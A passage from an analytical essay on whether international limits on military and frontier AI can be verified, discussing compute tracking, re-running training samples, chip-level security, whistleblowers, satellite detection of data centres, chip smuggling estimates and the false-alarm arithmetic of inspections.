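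Better monitoring technology therefore does not always help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues, using small satellites and AI as examples, that information collected to check an agreement can also be used to gain a military advantage. A better satellite might make inspections unnecessary. Better analysis of what inspectors bring home means the rival needs fewer visits, but it also makes each visit more dangerous for the host. Whether the range between t-min and t-max widens or narrows depends on which of these effects is larger.

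### Not all of AI is equally hard to tell apart

Vaynman and Volpe rate AI as a whole. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, a paper written at OpenAI, applies their idea to each stage in the development of a foundation model, meaning a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. The ratings vary a good deal:

- **Algorithms: very low.** Developers everywhere know the broad principles, and they guard the details closely.
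- **Data: low.** The general data used to train a model says little about its purpose. The smaller set used to adapt it later may say more, for instance if it consists of satellite images of missile sites.
- **Compute: low to medium.** Equipment in the field has to be durable and secure, and it often uses older chips than a commercial data centre. Military researchers, however, may use the same chips as everyone else.
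- **Software: medium.** Much depends on who is using it and what they have connected it to.
- **Military hardware: high.** Outsiders can observe what type it is, how an army tests it and where it is deployed.

Hickey gives the American Aegis missile defence system as an example of what hardware can reveal. In 2009, Vladimir Putin could support its deployment in the Black Sea because the system was of little use against Russian missiles. Its limits showed that the United States was concerned with Iran.

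These ratings are one author's judgements, not measurements, and Hickey agrees that foundation models are highly integrated and generally hard to distinguish. In practice, this means governments should limit weapons rather than models. That looks feasible for missiles and large drones, because inspectors can check their number and range regardless of the software they run. But it would not restrict a model that plans cyberattacks, which needs no countable weapon. The weapon is the easiest part of a military AI system to distinguish, but inspecting it reveals the least about the AI. Inspectors would count the two identical drones the same way, even though one fires without human approval.

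### How missiles became easier to distinguish

Long-range missiles were once hard to distinguish from space rockets too. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union launched its satellites from the same facilities as its nuclear missiles, using the same boosters. American intelligence reported in 1962 that it had found the main sites of the Soviet space programme, but it had trouble telling space activity from missile activity. When the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles in 1964, the Americans wanted to inspect space launch sites as well as missile sites. The Soviet government refused, and the talks failed.

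By the early 1970s, the problem had largely gone away. Both countries had moved their missiles into hardened underground silos at remote sites. Space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known launch pads above ground. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence told the two apart without difficulty. Washington stopped demanding inspections, and in 1972 the superpowers agreed on their first limits on long-range missiles.

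Vaynman has co-written two differing accounts of this success. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, which let each side check on the other without inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe accept that satellites improved but point out that the 1971 estimate attributed the change to differences between the rockets themselves. Both probably mattered, because the two kinds of rocket had to look different and the satellites had to be good enough to show it.

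The missile case shows that government decisions can change a technology's position. It is weaker evidence that governments will do this on purpose, because they put missiles in silos so that the missiles would survive an attack, and easier verification was a side effect. With AI, military convenience may make verification harder, since adapting a commercial product is often cheaper than building a separate military one. Some missiles already use AI to choose targets and plan routes, and Vaynman and Volpe expect such advances to make them harder to tell apart from small commercial drones.

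Of the five technologies that changed position in Vaynman and Volpe's data, three (biotechnology, drones and space technology) moved into the dead zone and none moved out. American analysts could identify the purpose of early Soviet satellites fairly well, but by the 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite could either repair or wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons, while the Americans insisted that it was a civilian vehicle. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 ended without a ban. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections thorough enough to verify a ban could reveal too much about American space systems.

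### The AI cartel

States that cannot limit a technology may still be able to limit its use, as Vaynman and Volpe suggested for AI in 2023. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 did this for chemical and biological weapons, banning their use in war but not their production. An army can tell without inspections that it is under gas attack, but nobody can respond until the damage is done.

Their 2025 essay goes further and proposes an "AI cartel", in which the leading states and companies would agree to keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Members might put a digital watermark in every military system, run these systems on special chips or isolated networks, and require them to explain their decisions in terms people can follow. Auditors would check for these features. Countries outside the cartel would have to adopt the same rules before buying advanced military AI from its members.

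The model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports and impose stricter conditions on outsiders. Vaynman and Volpe think companies would join for commercial reasons, as they have with other schemes. For example, wood certified as coming from well-managed forests sells at a higher price. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention because exclusion from regulated markets might have cost them $600 million a year. Governments are also large customers for AI and could refuse to buy from companies that stayed out.

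A footnote to the essay lists three conditions for the cartel to work. The first state to achieve a breakthrough must not gain an overwhelming advantage over its rivals, disguising military systems as civilian ones must not bring large or lasting benefits, and the rules must not force companies to reveal information that would weaken them. If any of these conditions fails, the temptation to cheat may be too strong for anyone to join.

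The first condition is already in dispute. Vaynman and Volpe assume the leading countries will reach major advances at nearly the same time. If Amodei is right that AI is already speeding up its own development, a small lead might grow into a large one. Daley observes that a country expecting a decisive and lasting lead would have little reason to accept even a system of mutual warning. The cartel would need both the United States and China, the two countries most likely to hope for such a lead.

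A cartel would also need something to withhold from outsiders. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has this because it controls equipment that is hard to make. Vaynman and Volpe reject the idea that a single dominant country could set the rules for AI, because development is spread too widely and lacks the choke points of other technologies. That is also a problem for a cartel, because an outsider that can download a capable model and adapt it for its army does not need to accept the members' conditions.

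The audits have the original problem, because auditors would have to examine military AI systems, and Vaynman and Volpe say states will refuse that kind of access. Checking for a watermark might reveal less than examining a whole model, but it identifies only the systems whose owners have chosen to label them. A government that wanted to hide a military model would leave the watermark off, and the model would look like a civilian system to an inspector.

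## The case that chips and data centres make AI verifiable

People who think AI can be verified want inspectors to monitor the computing used to train a model rather than search for the finished file. The largest training runs occupy tens of thousands of chips for months, and those chips need buildings, power lines and cooling.

A short calculation gives the scale. Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the highest threshold in any current regulation according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its researchers' recent papers. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American organisation that works on ways to halt dangerous AI development.) A modern AI chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that useful work comes to 40 percent of the peak, a share that engineers call utilisation. In 90 days, or about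 7.8 million seconds, one chip then completes

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations,

and the run needs

10²⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000 chips.

If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, the run needs about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 37,000 American homes use. At $30,000 each, a typical price for Nvidia's H100 chip a few years ago, the chips alone cost nearly $1 billion.

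The same run would take almost eight years on 1,000 chips, and about a thousand years on the eight chips of a single server, which can be enough to run a stolen model.

These figures are rough, and better training methods will let developers reach the same abilities with fewer chips. Inspectors could count the chips, but they would have to count carefully, because 32,000 is a small share of the world's supply. One forecast put Nvidia's H100 shipments for 2024 at 1.5 to 2 million, so about 2 percent of that year's production would have been enough.

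### Counting chips instead of uranium

In 2023, Baker reviewed three types of nuclear agreement for what they implied about AI development that relies on thousands of chips. He compared AI chips to uranium and plutonium, as ingredients that are hard to get and possible to track. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which Baker wrote with four co-authors in 2025, explains why tracking other ingredients would work less well. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little space.

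The comparison with plutonium fails once inspectors have found the chips. Plutonium in a sealed container is not in a bomb, but a chip in a declared data centre can train a permitted model one week and a forbidden one the next without moving, so inspectors also have to know what it computed.

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips securely log traces of their work, so that inspectors could later re-run parts of a declared training run and check whether they got the same results. Baker and colleagues drew on 18 interviews with experts to expand this approach into a wider scheme. Under it, inspectors must show four things: that the declared computing took place as described, that the models and data involved obey the rules, that the declared data centres did no other large jobs, and that there are no large undeclared data centres. The scheme is about as strong as the weakest of these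 checks, because a government that wants to cheat will choose that one to evade.

Verification starts with the developers' own reports. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the European Union, the United States and China already have self-reporting requirements, but that these do not replace outside oversight.

Baker and colleagues cover only computing that takes thousands of chips several months. Most of their methods would not detect someone running a copied model on one server, and none of them determines which rules would make AI safer.

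### Re-running samples

Developers save snapshots of a model's weights throughout training. Suppose a company declares its code, its data and a thousand snapshots. An inspector picks a snapshot at random, loads it on a separate computer, runs the declared code on the declared data, and checks whether the result matches the next snapshot.

If a fraction f of these segments is false, the chance that n random checks will catch at least one is about

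1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

When 5 percent of the segments are false, 60 checks give a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. The checks repeat 6 percent of the run, which takes far less computing than FlashProve's cryptographic proofs, at 72 times the original computing. But to keep pace with the 32,000-chip run, the inspectors would still need about 1,900 similar chips of their own.

Random checks are much weaker when the deception is concentrated in one place. A company could splice together the records of two runs, leaving a single false segment at the join. Checking 60 of a thousand segments at random would then have only a 6 percent chance of finding it. The remedy is to run a test that needs little compute on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

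Even a record that reproduces perfectly may be a forgery, because a company might construct data that leads to a set of weights it already has. Baker and colleagues report two defences that Choi and colleagues tested in 2023. The company has to use its data in a verifiably random order, which prevents it from arranging the data to suit the forgery. Inspectors also check whether each snapshot has memorised the data most recently used to train it, as genuine snapshots usually have. The experiments were limited. A random order is also impossible when a model generates new training data as it learns, which is common in reinforcement learning. The company might also submit "training" code that copies finished weights from a data file. Inspectors would have to examine the code for tricks like this, and nobody has shown that the known defences stop all of them.

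The same approach works for inference, where inspectors re-run a random sample of the prompts a model has answered. An old difficulty was that two computers can round numbers differently and give slightly different answers, and an operator could hide information in those differences. Naci Cankaya of MIRI found that most of this apparent randomness comes from how operators arrange their hardware and software. MIRI reports that if the operator records those details, an inspector can reproduce the answers exactly, even on different hardware.

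Both sides must also be able to trust the computer that does the checking. Baker and colleagues suggest a "trusted cluster", which the inspectors supply and operate while the host controls everything that leaves the building, perhaps by blocking radio signals and searching people on their way out. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) proposes instead that each government repeat the work on computers it trusts and that the two then compare results under controlled conditions, so that neither would need to trust the other's chips.

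### Three layers of hardware

Baker and colleagues organise their methods into six layers. Each layer, if fully built, could cover all four parts of the inspectors' job, so the others would serve as backup if one failed.

Layer 1 is a set of security features inside the AI chips. With secure boot, a chip starts only with approved system software. That software could make the chip sign a certificate for each job, recording which code and data produced which model. Because the record comes from inside the chip, this layer could be the most precise of the six. The record is reliable only if the host cannot alter the chip or extract its secret signing key. In an agreement between the United States and China, each government might also have to trust chips designed in the other country. Inspectors could check a random sample by stripping the chips down and scanning each level under an electron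 microscope, though this destroys the chips.

Some of the technology exists, and Nvidia and Huawei have released or announced versions of it. Britain's AI Security Institute has used similar features in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But such features have a poor security record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module. Manufacturers usually cannot repair flaws in finished hardware, and replacing four million H100 chips would cost about $120 billion. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the protected modes on current chips are better suited to small checks on a single chip than to certifying a full training run.

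In Layer 2, devices called network taps sit on the cables between chips or servers and copy a random sample of the data passing through. Inspectors then check whether this traffic fits the declared job. Each side must be confident that the other has not tampered with the taps, and the host must either leave the data unencrypted or share the keys. Tapping the links between individual chips would reveal the most, but manufacturers would have to redesign advanced hardware to allow it. Links between servers are easier to tap but reveal less, and even there one tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. The hardest step is proving from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program, which nobody knew how to do when Baker and colleagues wrote.

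*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), by Cankaya and colleagues, offers a way around part of this by tapping only the wires that enter or leave a facility. A gateway device removes hidden messages from the traffic and sends the inspectors a hash of what passes through. The inspectors never see the data, but they can ask the owner to resend an earlier input and check that the hashes match. A secret job might still run inside the building, but its owner would have trouble getting the results out. The design does not address undeclared computers elsewhere.

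Layer 3 uses sensors, such as power meters, to measure how hard the chips are working. Inspectors add up the hours that the chips were active and subtract the hours that the declared work should have taken:

hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation).

The count of declared operations comes from re-running samples, so this layer needs a trusted cluster as well as sensors. It also depends heavily on the inspectors' estimate of utilisation, and utilisation can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent. In the example above, 32,000 chips provide about 69 million chip-hours over 90 days. At 40 percent utilisation, the declared run uses them all. If the company has secretly reached 50 percent, it can finish the declared run in 56 million chip-hours and use the rest for another 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. If the inspectors assume 50 percent to be safe, an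 honest company that manages only 40 percent cannot account for a fifth of its chip-hours.

Baker and colleagues hope to narrow that gap with better models of how different jobs use chips and power. Rahman and Tajdari of MIRI have built a program that uses measurements such as memory use and power consumption to distinguish training from other work, and describe how to train such programs to spot disguised training runs. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that doing this from power readings would probably be difficult against a determined state.

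Sensors measure how much computing took place, but reveal much less about what it produced. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online essay that makes the same case as Cankaya, argues that such totals are too coarse to expose secret development. It calls for evidence about each job, which Cankaya seeks by combining taps with re-running.

### Three layers of people

The other three layers rely on large projects being hard to keep secret. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper credits 287 contributors, and Google's Gemini paper credits 1,254. Neither figure includes all the people who built the data centres or supplied the parts.

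Layer 4 is a whistleblower programme. Someone whose computer and office are under surveillance cannot safely send a message, so Baker and colleagues suggest that the company regularly send staff to a nearby office that the inspectors have secured. If everyone stays for the same length of time, the company cannot easily tell who talked. Inspectors would show employees the relevant declarations and ask whether they match what the employees know. Financial rewards could also help. The US financial regulator, the SEC, awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023.

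Whistleblower protection could start soon. Aaron Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) identifies it as an easy first step that requires no new technology. This approach assumes that a violation involves enough people for at least one of them to talk. A government could make that less likely by choosing a small team, vetting its members carefully and watching them closely. The team could become even smaller as AI takes over more engineering.

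Interviews, which are layer 5, might expose a violation even if nobody wants to reveal it, because people who have agreed on a false story may contradict one another. Inspectors already use interviews in other fields, so this layer could be introduced quickly, but its usefulness depends heavily on how well the staff can lie. Better lie detectors would help, though Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could easily abuse them.

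Layer 6 is national intelligence, including informants, intercepted messages and hacking. It is already in use and does not need the host's cooperation. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than its own inspectors. Intelligence is harder to use as shared proof, because an agency may not want to show other countries how it obtained the evidence.

Baker and colleagues describe the six layers as "largely independent", which seems too generous. A small, loyal and well-guarded team could defeat all three layers that depend on people. Layers 2 and 3 both require computers that inspectors can trust and methods of data analysis that are still incomplete. The layers do reinforce each other in a different way, because anyone who tampers with a chip or builds a false set of records might talk.

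Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence could already provide some assurance. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around the hardware layers until substantial research has been done. In 2024, grants for one of the main hardware proposals came to $4.1 million, less than half a percent of the cost of the chips in the example.

### Access in place of technology

Locating AI chips best illustrates Scher and Thiergart's point that visits can replace missing technology. A future chip might prove its location by answering messages from servers around the world, since the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from the server. That works only if nobody can extract the chip's secret key and answer from somewhere else. Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately to count the chips and install cameras to check that they stay there.

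Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and developers can increasingly spread one training run across many smaller sites.

Access could also let inspectors limit what the chips can do. During training, chips must exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust the model's weights, while a chatbot's answers are only text. Engineers could therefore connect 128 chips to each other with fast links and give the group only a slow link to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, but it would be very inefficient as part of a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would have to examine the wiring and make sure nobody changed it, but would not have to read any code.

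*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, reaches similarly hopeful conclusions from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It finds that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware and, with a serious effort, could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years. Other agreements would require major investment in new infrastructure.

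How much access states would have to grant depends on what they want to ban. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit both the scale of AI training and dangerous research. Verifying a limit on research would probably require looking at what scientists are working on, whereas counting chips would not.

This is a good answer to the claim that the technology does not exist yet, but a weaker one to Vaynman and Volpe, who think governments will refuse the access. Governments may tolerate inspectors counting chips and installing cameras, but re-running parts of a training run requires a company to submit its code, data and weights, which are the secrets it most wants to protect. For access to replace technology in that case, the two governments need a way for an inspector to check this material without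 learning what it contains.

### Checking without learning the secret

Nuclear verification offers some useful precedents for AI. Hosts escort inspectors around a site, and the IAEA's inspectors can read their instruments on the spot instead of sending the data abroad. The United States and the Soviet Union also told each other where their nuclear bases were, although each could have used the list to choose targets. Baker and colleagues infer that governments might disclose where their data centres are, since an adversary would gain less from the locations than from the models inside.

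Under the proposal, the trusted cluster would analyse the models themselves and release as little as possible, ideally only whether the declared work complied. But even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if inspectors can keep asking questions. Twenty well-chosen questions are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million. The host therefore has to control which questions inspectors ask, how many they ask, and how long each answer is.

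Daley turns this into a general requirement called filterability. An inspection is filterable if the evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else the inspectors might learn, and if the host can check what they collected, kept and passed on. A promise by the inspectors to ignore what they should not see would not be enough. Daley wants technical experts to test how much each method reveals when inspectors use it repeatedly and combine the results with other information.

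Cankaya's gateway is partly filterable in this sense, because the inspectors hold only hashes until they ask for a sample. But someone still has to re-run the sample on the real data. The timing of a laboratory's reports could also show a rival how often the laboratory starts new experiments, even if the contents stay secret.

Daley points to recent work on "minimal disclosure" in which researchers measured and reduced the information leaked in six narrow verification tasks. This is evidence that engineers can measure and improve secrecy. It does not show that a whole inspection system would be safe against a hostile state, which Daley calls conjecture. Rules about what inspectors keep also cannot prevent an intelligence agency from combining their findings with satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific papers.

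Daley also worries that secrecy and suspicion could reinforce each other. A host that fears spying restricts the data it provides, which leaves the other government less certain that the host is complying. That government's domestic critics then demand closer inspections, which makes the host more afraid of spying. Filterability could slow this cycle by reducing what each inspection gives away, but Daley does not expect it to end the cycle.

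The two countries would also have to trust the tools. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published in November, takes up this problem. Its team of Chinese and Western researchers discusses three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The methods in Baker's scheme fit these headings fairly well. Whistleblowers and visiting inspectors provide oversight, re-running a sample is a kind of proof, and secure chips and network taps are infrastructure. Shih and colleagues want research that both countries can trust, because a device designed entirely by one side may look like a spying tool to the other. They note that the methods differ in maturity and that further work must involve public authorities and companies. The paper shows that researchers from both countries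 can discuss the problem together, but it does not commit either government to accept an inspector.

The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley recommends similar joint tests for AI, starting before governments have settled their negotiating positions, but in short cycles because AI is changing too fast for a twenty-year programme.

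## Whether cheating would be found in time

Even if a government opens every data centre it has declared, its rival may still wonder whether it has others. Inspectors can re-run samples, tap cables and interview staff only if they know which building to visit. They also need to arrive early. If they find a forbidden training run while it is under way, their governments can demand that it stop. If they find it after the owner has trained and copied the model, they still learn about the run but, as Daley points out, too late to warn anyone.

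### What outsiders can see now

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks AI data centres using commercial satellite images, building permits and company statements. According to its *Methodology*, its analysts tell a modern AI data centre from a warehouse by the cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, the rows of backup generators, and the electrical substation nearby.

The cooling equipment also lets them measure the site. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the analysts count the cooling units, estimate what each can handle from features such as the size of its fans, and calculate

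power for computing = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, they saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, which implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit gave almost exactly the same figure. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

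The method works in China too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when crews began clearing the land, to June 2025, when pictures showed cooling tower fans running at the first finished building. By August 2026, the campus had an estimated 170 megawatts of computing, equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A rival that noticed the clearing would have had 20 months to ask questions before any chips were running.

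If an estimate of 170 megawatts for a campus is too low by a factor of 1.4, the true figure could be 238 megawatts. The extra 68 megawatts would be more than the roughly 45 that a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs on H100s. Satellite images can therefore show that the campus exists and roughly how big it is, but they can't rule out a large undeclared run inside it.

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The database began with 13 American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The capacity it leaves out is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and on those that opened in 2024 or later, and most of its entries are still in the United States.

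Epoch AI's record is good evidence that outsiders can measure a known site, but much weaker evidence that they could find one whose owner wanted it to stay secret. Work at Horinger began with an official ceremony, and Epoch AI usually first hears of a site from a company, a news report or someone else's database. Its analysts have sometimes found sites themselves. They came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for one of Meta's, and they found an Amazon site in Mississippi knowing only the county, because the buildings resembled ones they had seen in Indiana. But none of these companies was trying to hide its sites.

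Satellite pictures can also be used to check what owners announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements with pictures of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, and finds that they do not always match. It covers only sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings that look like their neighbours. It also cites the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that pictures reveal little about the number or type of chips in a building.

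### How small a site can be

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that detection fails for data centres below about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. Their main evidence is a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to pick out data centres in satellite pictures. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

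The figure makes physical sense, though. A 10-megawatt site usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but its chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building looks unusual from above. Sites that use less power can use the same cooling equipment as ordinary commercial buildings.

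Whether that matters depends on the compute threshold. The times below assume the same chip speed and utilization as the earlier example of a 32,000-chip training run.

| H100s at the site | Power | What shows from outside | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁵ | Time for 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
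| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers beside a fairly small building | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | A large industrial site | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

The proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would forbid training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A violator with 10,000 chips would need about eight years to exceed the highest limit, and satellites would probably have noticed the site long before then. The agreement that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted sets the limit at 10²⁴, which a violator could exceed in under ten months with a container of 100 chips. That draft would also have inspectors monitor any group of more than 16 H100s, which is two servers. Satellites will not find two servers, so such an agreement would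 depend on tracking the chips themselves.

Cheating is also becoming possible at smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing chips do per watt grows about 1.6 times each year, so a 10-megawatt site built three years from now could do about four times the work of one built today. Better training methods also let smaller sites do more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes the growing success of training spread over many smaller clusters, which may not need cooling towers.

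Electricity records might reveal some of what satellites miss, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. But so do cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories. Researchers have estimated that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, few enough for investigators to check. A site using 0.1 megawatts would be one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers. The records also belong to the host's own utilities, and a site with its own generators might not appear in them.

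### Following the chips

Sales records offer another way to look for hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owned them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, about 30 times the 32,000 chips that could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

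Smuggling makes the accounts for China especially uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines allegations of chips being diverted from legitimate supply chains with reports of sellers inside China. Much of the range comes from a guess about what share of diversion is detected. Epoch AI assumes 10 to 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

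Many of the chips smuggled into China may sit in well-known data centres rather than secret ones. Selling them is legal there, and journalists found dozens of dealers doing so fairly openly. But an agreement would have to start with a list of who has which chips, and American officials would be checking China's list against an estimate whose upper end is more than five times its lower end.

The smuggling cases also show that cheating can be discovered only after the buyers have the chips. Epoch AI points out that detecting smugglers is easier than intercepting their goods, since catching a repeat offender once exposes all the earlier shipments.

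An agreement could at least stop the uncertainty from growing. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if governments tracked new chips from the factory, inspectors would need to search only for chips that had gone missing before the agreement began.

### How long a secret site might last

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a detailed estimate of how much computing power a secret programme could keep under Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to put nearly all their AI chips in data centres that both can audit. The group assumes that China begins a competent effort to divert chips a year before the agreement, and that American enforcement is also competent. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, China could keep between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 percent interval)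 without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group finds this tolerable because it calculates that a project with 1.5 percent of the computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is an estimate of how long the project would have to stay secret, not of how long it would actually stay secret.

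The two can be compared with a simple formula. If a search has a chance q of finding a site each year, the chance that the site is still hidden after n years is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If a search has a one-in-four chance of finding a hidden site each year, 75 percent of sites would go undetected for one year, 42 percent for three years and 6 percent for ten. Even this mediocre search would probably catch cheating that takes a decade, but it would usually fail to catch a run of 10²⁶ operations in time, since 10,000 chips can complete one in 290 days. The formula also overstates the chance of detection, because a site that has escaped notice for three years may be one that the searchers' methods cannot detect at all.

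So the decade matters more than the 1.5 percent, and it rests on assumptions that can be disputed. The group treats computing power as a main driver of progress, and in its scenario the two governments also hold back research into better algorithms. If a small secret team found a much more efficient method, the period could be shorter than a decade. Even a small share of a huge total is a lot of chips. One median estimate from the project's modelling, before allowing for detection, gave the secret programme the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. According to *Additional research for Plan A*, members of the group had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

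Secret uranium enrichment plants are the nearest historical comparison. A centrifuge plant can fit inside an ordinary industrial building or under a mountain, and it uses far less electricity than a large AI cluster. An Iranian exile group exposed Iran's plant at Natanz in 2002, and Western leaders revealed another near Qom in 2009, both before enrichment had begun there. North Korea hid its plant more successfully. Satellites had photographed its nuclear complex at Yongbyon for decades, but outsiders first saw the enrichment hall there in 2010, when the North Koreans showed it to visiting American scientists and said it was already running.

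These cases can't give us a detection rate, because the list leaves out any plant that was never found. They suggest that informants and intelligence agencies matter at least as much as pictures. A large AI cluster should be easier to see than a centrifuge hall, but finding it late would be worse. Enriched uranium takes time to accumulate and inspectors can still weigh it, whereas a finished model may already have been copied to several places.

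The balance between hiding and finding may also change. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* simulates a future in which AI steadily makes it easier to build a secret nuclear programme, while detection improves only in occasional steps. In the simulation, uncertainty about what is detectable grows. That result depends on the growth rates the model assumes, so it warns of what could happen but does not show how likely it is.

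Governments that find a violation may also delay announcing it, which gives the violator more time. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* cites research by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, who found that states hesitate to announce a violation when doing so would expose how they learned of it.

### Fifty-four alarms

Even a good search produces mostly false alarms when cheating is rare. Suppose that inspectors screen 1,000 sites, of which 5 are covert. Their method flags 90 percent of the covert sites and wrongly flags 5 percent of the innocent ones. On average, they get

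0.90 × 5 = 4.5 real alarms

and

0.05 × 995 ≈ 50 false ones.

That makes about 54 alarms, of which four or five are real. Each alarm therefore has only about an 8 percent chance of being right, although most people would call the method accurate. The two rates are invented, but 1,000 is a realistic number of sites, since it falls within the estimate for data centres above 10 megawatts. If inspectors included sites down to 0.1 megawatts, they might have 30,000 to screen, and the same method would produce about 1,500 false alarms.

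Inspectors can reduce false alarms by checking the 54 flagged sites with a second method. If it has the same error rates but makes unrelated mistakes, six or seven sites remain flagged, of which about four are actually covert sites. But the inspectors now miss about one covert site in five instead of one in ten. The two methods' mistakes may also be related. Both a satellite analyst and someone reading electricity bills could mistake a cryptocurrency mine for a covert site, because it needs a lot of cooling and draws steady power.

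Inspectors then have to visit the sites that remain on the list. Most visits would be to sites that comply with the agreement, and some of those sites would have secrets to protect, such as a military laboratory doing permitted work. The host would see a rival repeatedly asking to enter buildings where nothing forbidden was happening, which is also what it would see if the rival were using the agreement to spy.

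### How sure is sure enough

In the test-ban talks of 1963, Washington wanted seven inspections a year and Moscow offered three. If inspectors faced 54 equally suspicious alarms, seven visits would give them about an even chance of reaching at least one covert site in the first year, and three visits would give them about one chance in four. A careful government might think that either chance would deter a cheat, or that neither would.

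The two governments chose their numbers by making a political judgement about how much doubt they would accept, not by a calculation like this. Daley stresses that neither number came from a seismic expert.

Daley takes this point from Nancy Gallagher, who wrote a history of the politics of nuclear verification. In Daley's account, she argues that the quality of the instruments never settles what counts as adequate verification. Scientists can measure the instruments' limits and engineers can estimate how difficult evasion would be, which narrows the range of reasonable opinion, but politicians still have to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

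The test-ban debate also shows how people can use honest doubt as a tactic. Setting off a nuclear explosion in a large underground cavity does weaken the signal that reaches distant seismographs, so a country could in theory hide a test this way. How useful this would be to a cheat depended on the geology, the difficulty of digging the cavity, and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a ban assumed that all of these would favour the cheat, and treated any remaining chance of evasion as fatal to a treaty. Supporters emphasised how hard the trick would be and what would happen to a country caught trying it. Both sides made technical claims, but neither side's standard for how much risk to accept followed from the science.

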